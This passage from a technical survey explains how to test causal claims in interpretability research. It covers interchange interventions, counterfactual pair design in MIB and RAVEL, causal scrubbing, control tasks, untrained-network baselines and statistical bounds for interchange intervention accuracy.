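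A related fault occurs when the predicted output matches the answer for the source input. A site that just carries that answer will then pass the test, whichever intermediate variable the researcher was looking for.

**A missing combination of values.** Suppose the generator never produces the input with o1 and o2 true and o3 false, but produces all other inputs equally often. Each variable still takes both values often, so a quick look at the data would show nothing wrong. But the missing input removes the whole second group of discriminating pairs and half of the first. Only 3 of the 49 remaining pairs are discriminating, and the false label's score rises from 81% to 94%.

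Filtering can have the same effect. *MIB* discards every example where the model answers the base or a source incorrectly, because a swap is hard to interpret if the model was already wrong. If a model usually fails on one combination of values, the filter removes most examples of that combination, so researchers should compute D again after filtering.

**Some false hypotheses pass every test that swaps only one variable at a time.** For example, a network might store its one input x in three places and output whichever value at least two of them hold. A researcher claims that none of the three places matters and that the network gets its answer from somewhere else. When the researcher swaps any one place, the other two still agree, so the output never changes and the claim passes for every base and source. If the researcher swaps two places at once, the output changes whenever base and source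 have different values of x, and the score falls to 50%.

### Balancing in published experiments

Geiger and colleagues took precautions against several of these faults when they tested distributed alignment search. For hierarchical equality, they built 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs for each algorithm, with equal numbers of True and False labels. For the algorithm with two equality variables, they chose at random between swapping one variable from one source and swapping both from two different sources. Mixing single and joint swaps guards against the majority problem.

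Equal numbers of True and False labels do not by themselves balance the intermediate variables. The objects in this task are random vectors, which practically never coincide by chance, so the generator has to create equal pairs on purpose. Let p be the share of inputs in which the first two objects are equal and q the share in which the last two are. If the two are independent, the correct output is True with probability

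$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

This equals one half if either p or q is one half. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the labels are balanced, but Y2 has the same value in base and source on 82% of random pairs, so an idle site scores 82% when tested as Y2. If each equality holds half the time, an idle site scores 50% for either variable, and an IIA near 0.5 then does mean that the swaps have no effect.

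A carefully chosen pair can rule out many rivals at once, even when the answer is only yes or no. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a pair from a task in which Alpaca, a language model, decides whether an amount of money lies within a price bracket. The base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer to both is No, because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. The proposed variable is whether the amount is above the lower bound. If the site carries this variable, the swap should change the base answer to Yes, because the base amount is already below its upper bound and the swap changes the variable from false to true.

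| What the site might carry | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | Yes |
| The amount itself | No (9.50 is above 7.50) |
| The bracket | No (1.50 is below 3.50) |
| Whether the amount is below the upper bound | No |
| The final answer | No |
| Nothing | No |

If the network outputs Yes, that counts against all five rivals. If it outputs No, that counts against the proposed variable, but a researcher would need different pairs to find out which rival is correct.

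Sometimes no counterfactual pair can tell rival variables apart. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first sentence entails the second because every taxi is a car, and a negation in the sentences reverses the direction. The proposed variable was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. In the ninth layer, the best site for this variable reached an IIA of 1.00.

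A site that stored only the two words would have passed the same test. Copying "taxi" and "car" into the base run lets the later layers compute that "taxi" entails "car", which has the same effect as copying the conclusion. D is therefore 0 for these two rivals on every pair.

The researchers separated them by keeping the learned site fixed and searching inside it for a smaller subspace to swap, one that carried the identity of a single word. They found one with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98 and concluded that the site was "a 'data structure' of two word identity representations" and not a record of the entailment. The same search inside the site for Y1 in the hierarchical equality network reached only 0.50 to 0.51, which gave no sign that this site just stored the objects.

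A counterfactual pair is useful for telling rival variables apart only if each rival yields a definite prediction for it. If a word swap puts "tree" next to "car", the algorithm has no clear answer, because neither word entails the other in the intended sense. Geiger and colleagues therefore chose replacement words that were more general or more specific than the word already in the base.

### The counterfactual datasets in MIB

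In most experiments, researchers generate pairs for their own hypothesis, which makes results hard to compare. *MIB* fixes the source inputs for each base in advance, with separate sets of sources for different purposes. It notes that naive ways of sampling sources can "undersample or exclude crucial settings".

Multiple-choice questions are the clearest case. The benchmark's algorithm finds the position of the correct option (a number from 1 to 4) and then looks up the letter printed there. A site in the network might carry either the position or the letter. Some source inputs move the correct option, some change the letters, and some do both. For example, the base input might list four colors under the letters A, B, C and D, with the correct color fourth, so the answer is D.

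| Source | If idle | If the site carries the position | If the site carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option second, letters A B C D | D | B | B |
| Correct option fourth, letters Q R S T | D | D | T |
| Correct option second, letters Q R S T | D | B | R |

Moving only the option cannot separate position from letter, because position 2 has the letter B in both prompts. Changing only the letters separates them, but the predicted output is then the same for a site that encodes position as for an idle site. Changing both gives a different prediction for each of the three cases: position, letter and an idle site.

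The scores fit this analysis. Muratore and Mathis swapped random, untrained subspaces and scored them as the position variable, getting 33% for every model on both multiple-choice tasks in the benchmark. A swap with no effect should score one third, because *MIB* averages its scores over three sets of sources and the position should stay the same in one of them. Distributed alignment search averaged 77% to 78% over the layers of three models on the simple color questions, and 91% to 100% in the best layer. Those scores should be compared with a floor of 33%, not zero.

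Copying the whole activation vector reveals the other rival variable, the answer letter. In the best layer, the copy moved the letter correctly in 99% to 100% of cases for all three models. When tested for the position instead, it scored only 44% to 49% averaged over layers. The designers attribute this low average to the whole-vector swap assigning both variables to the same site.

The arithmetic set tests for the carry in two-digit addition. It combines two kinds of sources, and half of the sources are random. In one example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The source has no carry, so copying its carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The answer would stay 42 if the site had no effect on it, and would become 77 if the site stored the whole answer, so this pair distinguishes all three cases. But a random source leaves the carry unchanged about half the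 time, and a site with no effect then passes the test.

The other half of the sources are chosen so that the swap always changes the answer while as much of the input as possible stays fixed. According to the benchmark's description, these sources leave the carry unchanged, but in its example, base 17 + 75 and source 11 + 71, the carry goes from 1 to 0 and the predicted answer from 92 to 82. An idle site fails here, but a site that holds the answer passes, because 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. In this example at least, each kind of source makes up for a weakness in the other.

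A swap at an idle site, which has no effect, should pass on half of the pairs in the random half, or 25% of all pairs. Random subspaces scored 26%. Distributed alignment search averaged 31% for the language model Gemma-2 and 54% for Llama-3.1. Gemma-2's result is barely above the 25% baseline, and the benchmark's designers also treat it as chance.

A third set, from the RAVEL benchmark, concerns facts about cities. The variables are a city's country, continent and language, and each prompt asks for one of them, as in "Paris is on the continent of". Half of the base prompts ask for the variable that the researcher swaps, so the answer should change. The other half ask for a different variable, so the answer should stay the same. Swapping a site that carries everything about the city changes every answer and so passes only the first half, while swapping a site that has no effect on the answers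 passes only the second. Whole-vector swaps in Gemma-2 scored an average of 45% to 49% over the layers. Later benchmarks and papers score the second half of such sets separately to measure how well a method isolates a variable.

These sets were all built to separate the rivals their designers thought of, so a fixed list of pairs can leave other rivals permanently untested. For example, the multiple-choice pairs distinguish the position from the letter, but they aren't designed to distinguish the position from some other property that happened to change whenever the correct option moved. A researcher with a new rival in mind has to compute its predictions on the existing pairs and add more pairs if D is too low.

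Careful pairing may matter more for testing a site than for finding it. Muratore and Mathis trained on the multiple-choice questions with different pairings, at one layer of Gemma-2. Shuffling which source went with which base, while keeping the same prompts, lowered the score by 0.07 to 1.34 percentage points, depending on the training target. Drawing the sources from a narrower pool lowered it by 5.63 points. Random pairing over all 383 eligible prompts reached 90.8%, against 91.4% for the curated list with its prescribed answers, so a large and varied pool of sources was nearly enough for learning the subspace. But the experiment covered only one variable in one layer, and the researchers could measure the small differences only because the benchmark's test pairs separated the position from its rivals.

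### Causal scrubbing

An older design uses swaps that should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. The experimenter swaps as many of them as the hypothesis permits and measures whether the network still performs its task.

The hypothesis names the sites that matter and the feature that each one carries. It also implies that everything else is irrelevant. Starting at the output and working back toward the input, the experimenter makes two kinds of replacement:

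- At a site that supposedly carries a feature, the activations come from another randomly chosen input that has the same value of that feature. If the feature is "the first number is greater than 3", an input starting with 5 can borrow from one starting with 8.
- At every site that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, the activations come from any random input.

Each borrowed activation is itself computed from other replaced activations, so a single run can combine many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

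In the three-variable example, the researcher claims that the site carries y and that the rest of the network is irrelevant. The test therefore takes the site's activations from a source with the same y as the original input, and "o1 and o2" from a random third input. The network combines the source's o3 with the third input's "o1 and o2", and if the claim is right, the result should equal the source's y. Over many runs, the source and the third input are independent random inputs, so this is the same comparison as in the ordinary swap, and the output is wrong 3/16 of the time.

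Most of these errors come from scrubbing the supposedly irrelevant part. Suppose the experimenter replaces only the site, again from sources with the same y. When y is false, o3 is false in every eligible source and in the original input, so the output stays correct. When y is true, which is 5/8 of the time, o3 is false in one eligible source in five, and "o1 and o2" is false in the original input three times in five. The output is wrong only when all three conditions hold, which happens in 5/8 × 1/5 × 3/5 = 3/40 of runs, so the false label looks 92.5% correct instead of 81%.

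Scrubbing is therefore good at exposing incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary interchange intervention on one site leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so it may not show that some other part also affects the answer. Redwood Research tested an account of a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the original network's score and 0% is its score when the correct answers are shuffled. A fairly general version of the account kept 84% to 88% of the performance, depending on which details they added, and the most specific version kept 72%. The test of the most specific version combined up to 51 inputs in one run, so testing one variable at a time could not have inflated its score.

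They also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The standard simple account of how a two-layer model does this kept only 35% of the performance. Allowing information to travel along several more routes raised the figure to 86%.

Scrubbing misses other coincidences. If two features always have the same value in the dataset, they permit exactly the same replacements, so scrubbing cannot determine which one a site carries. In the three-variable example, the false label again gets a perfect result if o1 and o2 are never both true in the dataset. Redwood Research acknowledge this limitation and add that the method also gives little indication of the problem when the correlation is high but not perfect.

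Scrubbing also never changes a feature's value at its site, so it does not test whether changing the feature has the predicted effect. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation is relevant permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. Because the method compares average performance over the dataset, scrubbing with a false hypothesis can make the network worse on some inputs and better on others without changing the average. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports false hypotheses that pass because of this cancellation.

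Few researchers adopted the method. In a later comment under the post, one of the authors suggested that it is awkward to implement and that it "makes your explanations look bad", in the author's view because the explanations are bad. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results.

The method can also run out of data, because every replacement has to come from an input already in the dataset. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. If so, there is nothing to exchange it for, and the hypothesis cannot fail the test. Writing the source inputs, as *MIB* does when it changes the answer letters, has an advantage here over only sampling them.

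## Swaps that should change nothing and networks that should fail

Suppose a researcher thinks a site stores a city's continent, and tests it only with swaps that should change the continent. A site that stores all the model's information about the city would also pass, and so would a site that stores the final answer, if the source prompt also asks for a continent. Testing more cities doesn't help, because all three kinds of site would still pass. The researcher also needs to test swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and to run the same search in places where it should find nothing.

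### Isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built the benchmark from which *MIB* took its questions about cities. The full version covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city has six attributes, namely its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The candidate sites lie in the activations at the last token of the entity's name (a token is a word or a piece of one). To test a site for attribute A, the experimenter swaps it under a base prompt that asks for A, and also under base prompts that ask for the other attributes. This gives two scores:

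$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[N(b_A, s) = A_s\big]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[N(b_B, s) = B_b\big]$$

N(b, s) is again the network's output after the swap, and Pr is the share of tested pairs that meet the condition. The base prompt b_A asks for attribute A, A_s is the value of A for the source's entity, B_b is the value of B for the base's entity, and k is the number of attributes. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged, averaged over all untargeted attributes.

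If the base prompts are about Paris, for example, the source can be "Tokyo is a large city". This sentence doesn't prompt the model for an attribute, so the source run contains no finished answer about continents that the swap could carry over.

| | Site carries only the continent | Site carries everything about the city | Site is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Asia | Asia | Europe |
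| "People in Paris speak" | French | Japanese | French |
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Isolation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues average the two scores into one, called Disentangle. Both of the useless sites score 50%, so that is roughly the baseline. The baseline is slightly lower in their experiments on the language model Llama-2, where an idle site would score about 48%, because the model answers about 95% of the selected prompts correctly without intervention.

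The first results were modest by comparison. On entities that were not in the training data, copying the whole vector scored 40.5%. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time, scored 48.6%, no better on average than a site with no effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 56.5%. It had been trained only on swaps that should change the answer, so Huang and colleagues added swaps that should not. This multi-task version, MDAS, scored 60.1% on new entities. On new wordings it scored 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for plain DAS.

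The averages conceal very different failures, as these scores on new entities show.

| Attribute | Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | DAS | 84% | 30% | 57% |
| Country of a city | MDAS | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Language of a city | Sparse autoencoder | 5% | 92% | 48% |
| Past tense of a verb | DAS | 92% | 12% | 52% |
| Past tense of a verb | MDAS | 1% | 88% | 45% |

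The isolation column shows that swapping the DAS site for the country usually disturbs the other attributes too. Without that column, the site would look like a strong match. For the past tense, adding isolation to the training produced a site where swaps change almost nothing, which is the easiest way to leave other attributes alone. Training on isolation also makes the isolation score weaker evidence, because gradient descent has optimized it directly. The evidence then comes from tests on new entities and new wordings.

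An isolation test can rule out a site that carries the whole entity or any other attribute that the test's prompts cover. It can't detect whether the site also carries an attribute that no prompt covers, such as a city's population in RAVEL.

### Later results on RAVEL

Scores have risen since 2024. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second neural network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each swap. It averaged 84.7% in the language model Llama-3, compared with 76.0% for MDAS.

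A chooser this powerful can pass both halves of the test without finding a site for the attribute. It can check whether the base prompt asks for the targeted attribute, swap somewhere effective if it does, and swap nothing if it doesn't. Cause and isolation would both be high even if every swap replaced the entire city rather than just the attribute. Sun and colleagues noticed this and hid the attribute in the base prompt from the chooser.

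Their best version also reads from one token in the source and writes to a different one in the base. If a site carries an attribute, we would expect it to be read and written in the same place. When the researchers encouraged the chooser to treat base and source alike, the average fell to 76.9%, mostly because of verbs, though this symmetric version did slightly better than the original on cities. When it was trained on all five entity types at once, it changed the targeted attribute in only 2% to 22% of swaps, depending on the type. It still averaged 54.8% because its isolation was nearly perfect, so reporting only the combined score would make this result look like partial success.

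RAVEL has also become a standard test for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) learns which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris and then scores cause and isolation as before. *C²R* (2026) uses the test to check that a new training penalty does no harm, and reports scores comparable to those without the penalty. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one autoencoder for Gemma-2 averages 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation over five training runs. These scores are far above the 48.6% from 2024, but the model and the way of selecting features are different too, so the autoencoder may not be the reason for the improvement.

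A fairer comparison applies the same selection procedure to plain neurons. *MIB* does this on its own tasks and finds that the autoencoder features do no better. For example, on school science questions in Gemma-2, the average score over layers for the position of the correct option was 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features.

### When attributes are entangled

An isolation test may fail because the model does not store the attributes separately. Huang and colleagues say that a perfect score on both halves may be unattainable, and that if two attributes proved inseparable, we would learn something about how the model organizes its knowledge.

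Some of the failures are expected. A city's country determines its continent, so if a model works out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. The isolation test counts this as an error. Many time zones have names such as "Asia/Shanghai", so a swap that changes the continent is likely to change the time zone too. With DAS, this happened in 62% of cases. The past tense of a verb practically identifies the verb, so a site that carries "escaped" almost inevitably carries the other attributes of "escape".

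None of the five supervised methods could separate latitude from longitude well, even though these are among the least correlated attributes in the benchmark. The methods also failed to separate country from language well. Because methods with different training objectives all failed on the same pairs, the cause seems to be in the model. Results also depend on the layer. MDAS's isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a researcher who looked only at layer 8 could have given up too early.

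*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with concepts such as sentiment and tense. Individual features typically responded to only one concept, but pushing a feature up or down often changed several. Observing that a feature responds to one concept therefore doesn't show that intervening on it will change only that concept.

A failed isolation test counts against the claim that the site carries only the country, but not against the weaker claim that it carries the country, perhaps along with the language. But if researchers could fall back on the weaker claim after seeing the results, they could excuse any failure. It is better to specify in the algorithm, before the test, how the language depends on the country. If the algorithm derives the language from the country, it predicts that people in Paris would speak Japanese if the city were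 moved to Japan, and an answer of "French" counts against it. A swap should change nothing only when the algorithm predicts no change, which need not be true for every attribute on a benchmark's list.

### Control tasks

Isolation tests don't measure how much of a score comes from the search, which matters more as maps become more flexible. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report substantial gains from nonlinear maps in a competition whose tasks include RAVEL. A control task estimates the search's contribution by running the search on a relation that we wouldn't expect the network to have learned.

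Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted this idea from research on probing. They used 29 tasks about English grammar and a family of language models called Pythia. In one task the base is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Each method proposes a single direction in the activations, and the experimenter swaps the value along it. The effect of the swap is

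$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right),$$

where y_b and y_s are the correct next words for base and source, p is the model's probability for a word before the swap, and p* is its probability after. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, and the swap changes these to 0.2 and 0.6. The effect is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. A swap that does nothing has an effect of 0.

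For the control, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences and their two classes but replaced the next words with arbitrary ones. In a task about gender, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No sensible mechanism in the model makes a woman's name lead to "give". They subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: difference in means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference in means |
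|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The difference in means is the direction from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. Before the subtraction, DAS scores far higher than the other methods in every model. Afterwards it scores lower than probing in every model with at least 160 million parameters, and lower than even the difference in means in the three largest. A single direction, fitted on 400 examples, was enough to make the models produce "dog" and "give" when required.

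The new ranking doesn't show that probes find truer sites. DAS trains on the model's outputs, so in the control it can search for a new direction that produces "dog" and "give". A probe learns only to tell the two classes apart, and its direction stays the same in the control because the classes do. Any effect it has on "dog" and "give" is accidental. At some sites this effect is negative, so subtracting it can make the probe's selectivity higher than its original effect. Arora and colleagues cautiously conclude that access to the outputs accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

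So a control task can rule out that the search would have scored as well on any relation, but it can't detect a wrong label. In the equal-inputs puzzle, a site that carried X1 but was labelled X2 would outscore an arbitrary relabelling by as much as if it were labelled correctly, because the two inputs sort the examples into the same classes.

### Other sites and other layers

Researchers can also run the same search where the variable should be missing. In the hierarchical equality network, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS matched both equality variables perfectly in the first hidden layer, but with the same number of dimensions it scored only 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. If the search could produce a match anywhere, it would have produced one in those layers too.

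*Interpretability at Scale* uses the token just before the first digit of the amount as a control site in the price-bracket task. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so it cannot have compared the amount with anything by that token. The control is valid only for variables that depend on the amount, because the model has already processed the bracket. Across the other tokens and layers, the algorithms that compare the amount with the bounds had high scores in a few places and scores near the baseline elsewhere. Two alternative algorithms, one built on the midpoint of the bracket and one on the bracket as a whole, scored somewhat above the baseline throughout but never reached a high score.

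The baseline came from random rotations. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one site for the algorithm that checks both bounds. Random rotations score about 0.60 for the midpoint and bracket algorithms, because swaps for those algorithms change the correct answer less often. This makes the two algorithms' best scores of 0.70 and 0.72 less impressive than they look. Random rotations measure how well the swaps score without a search, but not how well a search would score on a network with no algorithm to find.

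### Untrained networks

Researchers use networks with random weights for that. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that were right on hierarchical equality half the time, the rate expected by chance. DAS could not improve IIA at all when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, as the researchers had predicted. A wide random layer contains many random combinations of the inputs, and a search through enough of them will find some that happen to push the output the right way.

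They concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That seems too strong, because in the widest networks DAS made a network that cannot do the task imitate the algorithm more often than chance allows. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that DAS avoids this error when the layer is not much larger than the input. It is unclear whether a language model meets that condition. In Alpaca, the rotation acts on 4,096 dimensions and has 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

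*Interpretability at Scale* reports a test of the search on an untrained copy of LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca was made. The untrained copy gets almost nothing right on the price task. After the search, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. The search found ways to make the network output "yes" or "no", but at the sites where IIA was near chance, it found nothing that distinguished the two. It could also make the network output "dog" and "give". The researchers judged that this structure had arisen by chance and expected very large models to be more prone to it.

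Two follow-ups supported their judgment. When the prompts were changed, the match in the untrained network fell to 0%, while the match in Alpaca held up. The untrained network's match also fell to 0% in a second untrained network with different random weights, but this is weak evidence, because a rotation is fitted to the coordinates of one network and even a lawful match would probably fail in another.

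Arora and colleagues likewise found that DAS had an effect in a newly initialized Pythia model, and Sutter and colleagues later used nonlinear maps to reach perfect scores on untrained language models. A researcher who reports a high IIA should also report the score that the same search reaches on an untrained copy of the network. If the two scores are close, the match is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

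A large gap is more encouraging, but an untrained network is a weak comparison. A search can combine the orderly features of a trained network into a false match more easily than it can combine random features. A stricter comparison would use a trained network known to solve the task differently. Such networks are rare because someone has to build the mechanism in deliberately. *MIB* includes one network with a known mechanism, for indirect object identification, but uses it to test methods that trace connections between components rather than methods that match variables to sites.

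## How many interventions are enough, and what a score leaves out

The scores for a learned site, an idle site and an untrained network each come from a limited number of swaps, so a new set of pairs would give slightly different scores. A researcher comparing the scores needs to know how much they vary by chance. Testing more pairs reduces this variation but doesn't fix every weakness of a test.

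### IIA as an estimate

In their formal definition of IIA, Geiger and colleagues average over every combination of base and source inputs, with equal weight on each. Nobody can run every combination on a language model, so a published IIA is an estimate of some average. The method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* begins by writing down which one:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{B},\; i \sim \Pi}\big[Y(b, i)\big]$$

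Here b is a base input from the input distribution 𝓑, and i is an intervention from the intervention distribution Π, which covers the choice of source and of which parts of the site to swap. Y is the score of a single swap, which is either 1 or 0 for IIA but can lie in between for other measures. 𝔼 is the average over all possible draws. Because θ depends on both distributions, "an IIA of 0.95" means little unless the researcher states them.

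Averaging over interventions is also a weaker test than taking the worst case. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) first measures the distance between two models by their largest disagreement over all permitted interventions and inputs. It then allows an average over a stated distribution of interventions, because the worst case is sometimes irrelevant. For example, heating a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan practically never does that. Ignoring rare interventions is riskier when the aim is to detect an accidental match, because they may be the only ones that expose it.

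If a researcher fixes the number of pairs n in advance and draws them independently from the two distributions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \text{so a margin of } \varepsilon \text{ needs} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69. A margin of 2 percentage points requires 3.69 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 pairs, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400.

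Many experiments use far fewer pairs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses up to 100 per setting, which gives a margin of at least 13.6 points by the formula. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses 400, which gives 6.8 points. In *PLOT*, a faster way of finding sites, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use 200 per variable for multiple-choice questions, which gives 9.6 points.

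These margins are wider than necessary for high scores, because the formula must also cover a θ near 0.5, where chance variation is largest. If the true IIA were 0.99, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 300 pairs therefore rules out an IIA below 99% with 95% confidence. Small samples can also be enough for large effects. In the experiments on vision-language models, going from 50 pairs to 100 changed the peak effects by a median of only 0.01.

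The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in many test sets they are not. For binary addition, Chang and colleagues build 1,664 test pairs by combining each of 64 base inputs with 26 sources. If a site fails on one base, it may well fail on most of that base's 26 pairs, so the set could contain much less information than 1,664 independent pairs would.

### Checking while the test runs

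Researchers often check the score as results come in. Suppose a researcher wants to show that IIA is above 0.90, computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 50 pairs, and stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.90. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to push the interval too high, and the researcher keeps only the interval that met the goal. As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, the sample size is then random because it depends on the results.

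Medical statisticians worked out decades ago how repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of finding at least one "significant" difference between two treatments that are really the same, when the experimenter tests repeatedly at the 5% level.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
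| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks of the results as data accumulates, the error rate reaches 100%. Hoeffding's interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so it allows for some repeated checking in practice, but its guarantee holds only for a single sample size n chosen in advance.

A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all of them contain θ. A researcher can then look after every pair and stop at any time. The simplest construction divides the permitted error δ among the sample sizes. The interval at size n gets

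$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these shares add up to δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's formula gives the margin at each n. After 5,000 pairs, the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a researcher who committed to 5,000 in advance. Getting down to 2 points takes about 31,100 pairs instead of 4,600.

When failures are rare, using bets to build the sequence greatly reduces the number of swaps needed. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, the researcher imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each swap succeeding, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 10%. If those odds are fair, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, the researcher can reject a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, no matter how many times they checked the results along the way.

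*Certified Interventional Fidelity* limits the bets so that each success multiplies the money by at most 1.05. A site that never fails would therefore need at least 62 swaps to show an IIA above 0.90. In the paper's experiments, where the bets start at zero and grow, this took 64 swaps, while the simpler sequence needed 889.

The guarantee also held under a stopping rule meant to break it. In 500 runs, the author checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval still contained the true value in 96.6% of runs.

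Picking the best of many sites causes a similar problem. Chang and colleagues' full search on multiple-choice questions fitted distributed alignment search at 26 layers with ten subspace sizes each, or 260 candidates per variable. If all 260 had a true IIA of one third and the researcher scored each on a separate set of 200 pairs, the best would typically score about 0.43 by luck. Chang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best candidate on one set of pairs and scoring it on another. A researcher with only one set can divide δ by the number of candidates. For 260 candidates and a margin of 2 points, this raises the requirement from 4,600 pairs to about 11,600.

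These intervals concern one finished site and don't measure how stable the search is. A search on slightly different data might have found another site. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this for circuits, which are sets of network components that supposedly carry out a task. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original one and reran the whole search on each. They found that the circuits differed considerably, and therefore recommend routinely reporting this variation.

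### Looking for failures without changing the estimate

After seeing a few failures, a researcher naturally wants to test more swaps like them. This finds counterexamples faster, but a plain average over the results would then exaggerate the failure rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects for this with weights. The researcher draws each intervention from a mixture q of the original distribution Π and a distribution q̃ that concentrates on likely failures:

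$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q, \qquad w(i) = \frac{\Pi(i)}{q(i)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The researcher weights each result by w, so an intervention tested more often than it would be under Π counts for less. The mixture may depend on all earlier results, but the researcher must choose it before seeing the next one. Because a share 1 − α of the draws still comes from Π, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), and no single result can dominate the average.

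Suppose that 1% of the swaps in Π are of a kind that always fails and the rest always succeed. If α = 0.3 and q̃ puts all its probability on the failing kind, that kind makes up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the draws. The probability that ten draws include at least one failure rises from 10% under Π to 97%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so the weighted failure rate is 0.307 × 0.033, which is still 1%.

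### Experiments on digits and on GPT-2

The paper's main experiment uses a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The high-level model is a smaller network rather than a readable algorithm. It keeps 256 coordinates of the second hidden layer, each a neuron or a combination of neurons. For each pair of images, the experimenter swaps each of these coordinates with probability p, makes the corresponding swaps in the smaller network, and checks whether the two networks predict the same digit. The value of p is part of Π.

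| How the smaller network chooses its 256 units | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 | Samples to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1 (Hoeffding) | Same (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges neurons with learned maps | 0.984 | 0.559 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeps those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Keeps a random half | 0.954 | 0.521 | 3,549 | 249 |

At p = 0.1, all three smaller networks can be certified as having an IIA of at least 0.90. At p = 0.5, none comes close to that threshold, although the networks and images are the same. The choice of agreement measure also starts to affect the score at p = 0.5. In a separate comparison at that value, the score was 0.674 based on matching digits and 0.578 based on the full output probabilities.

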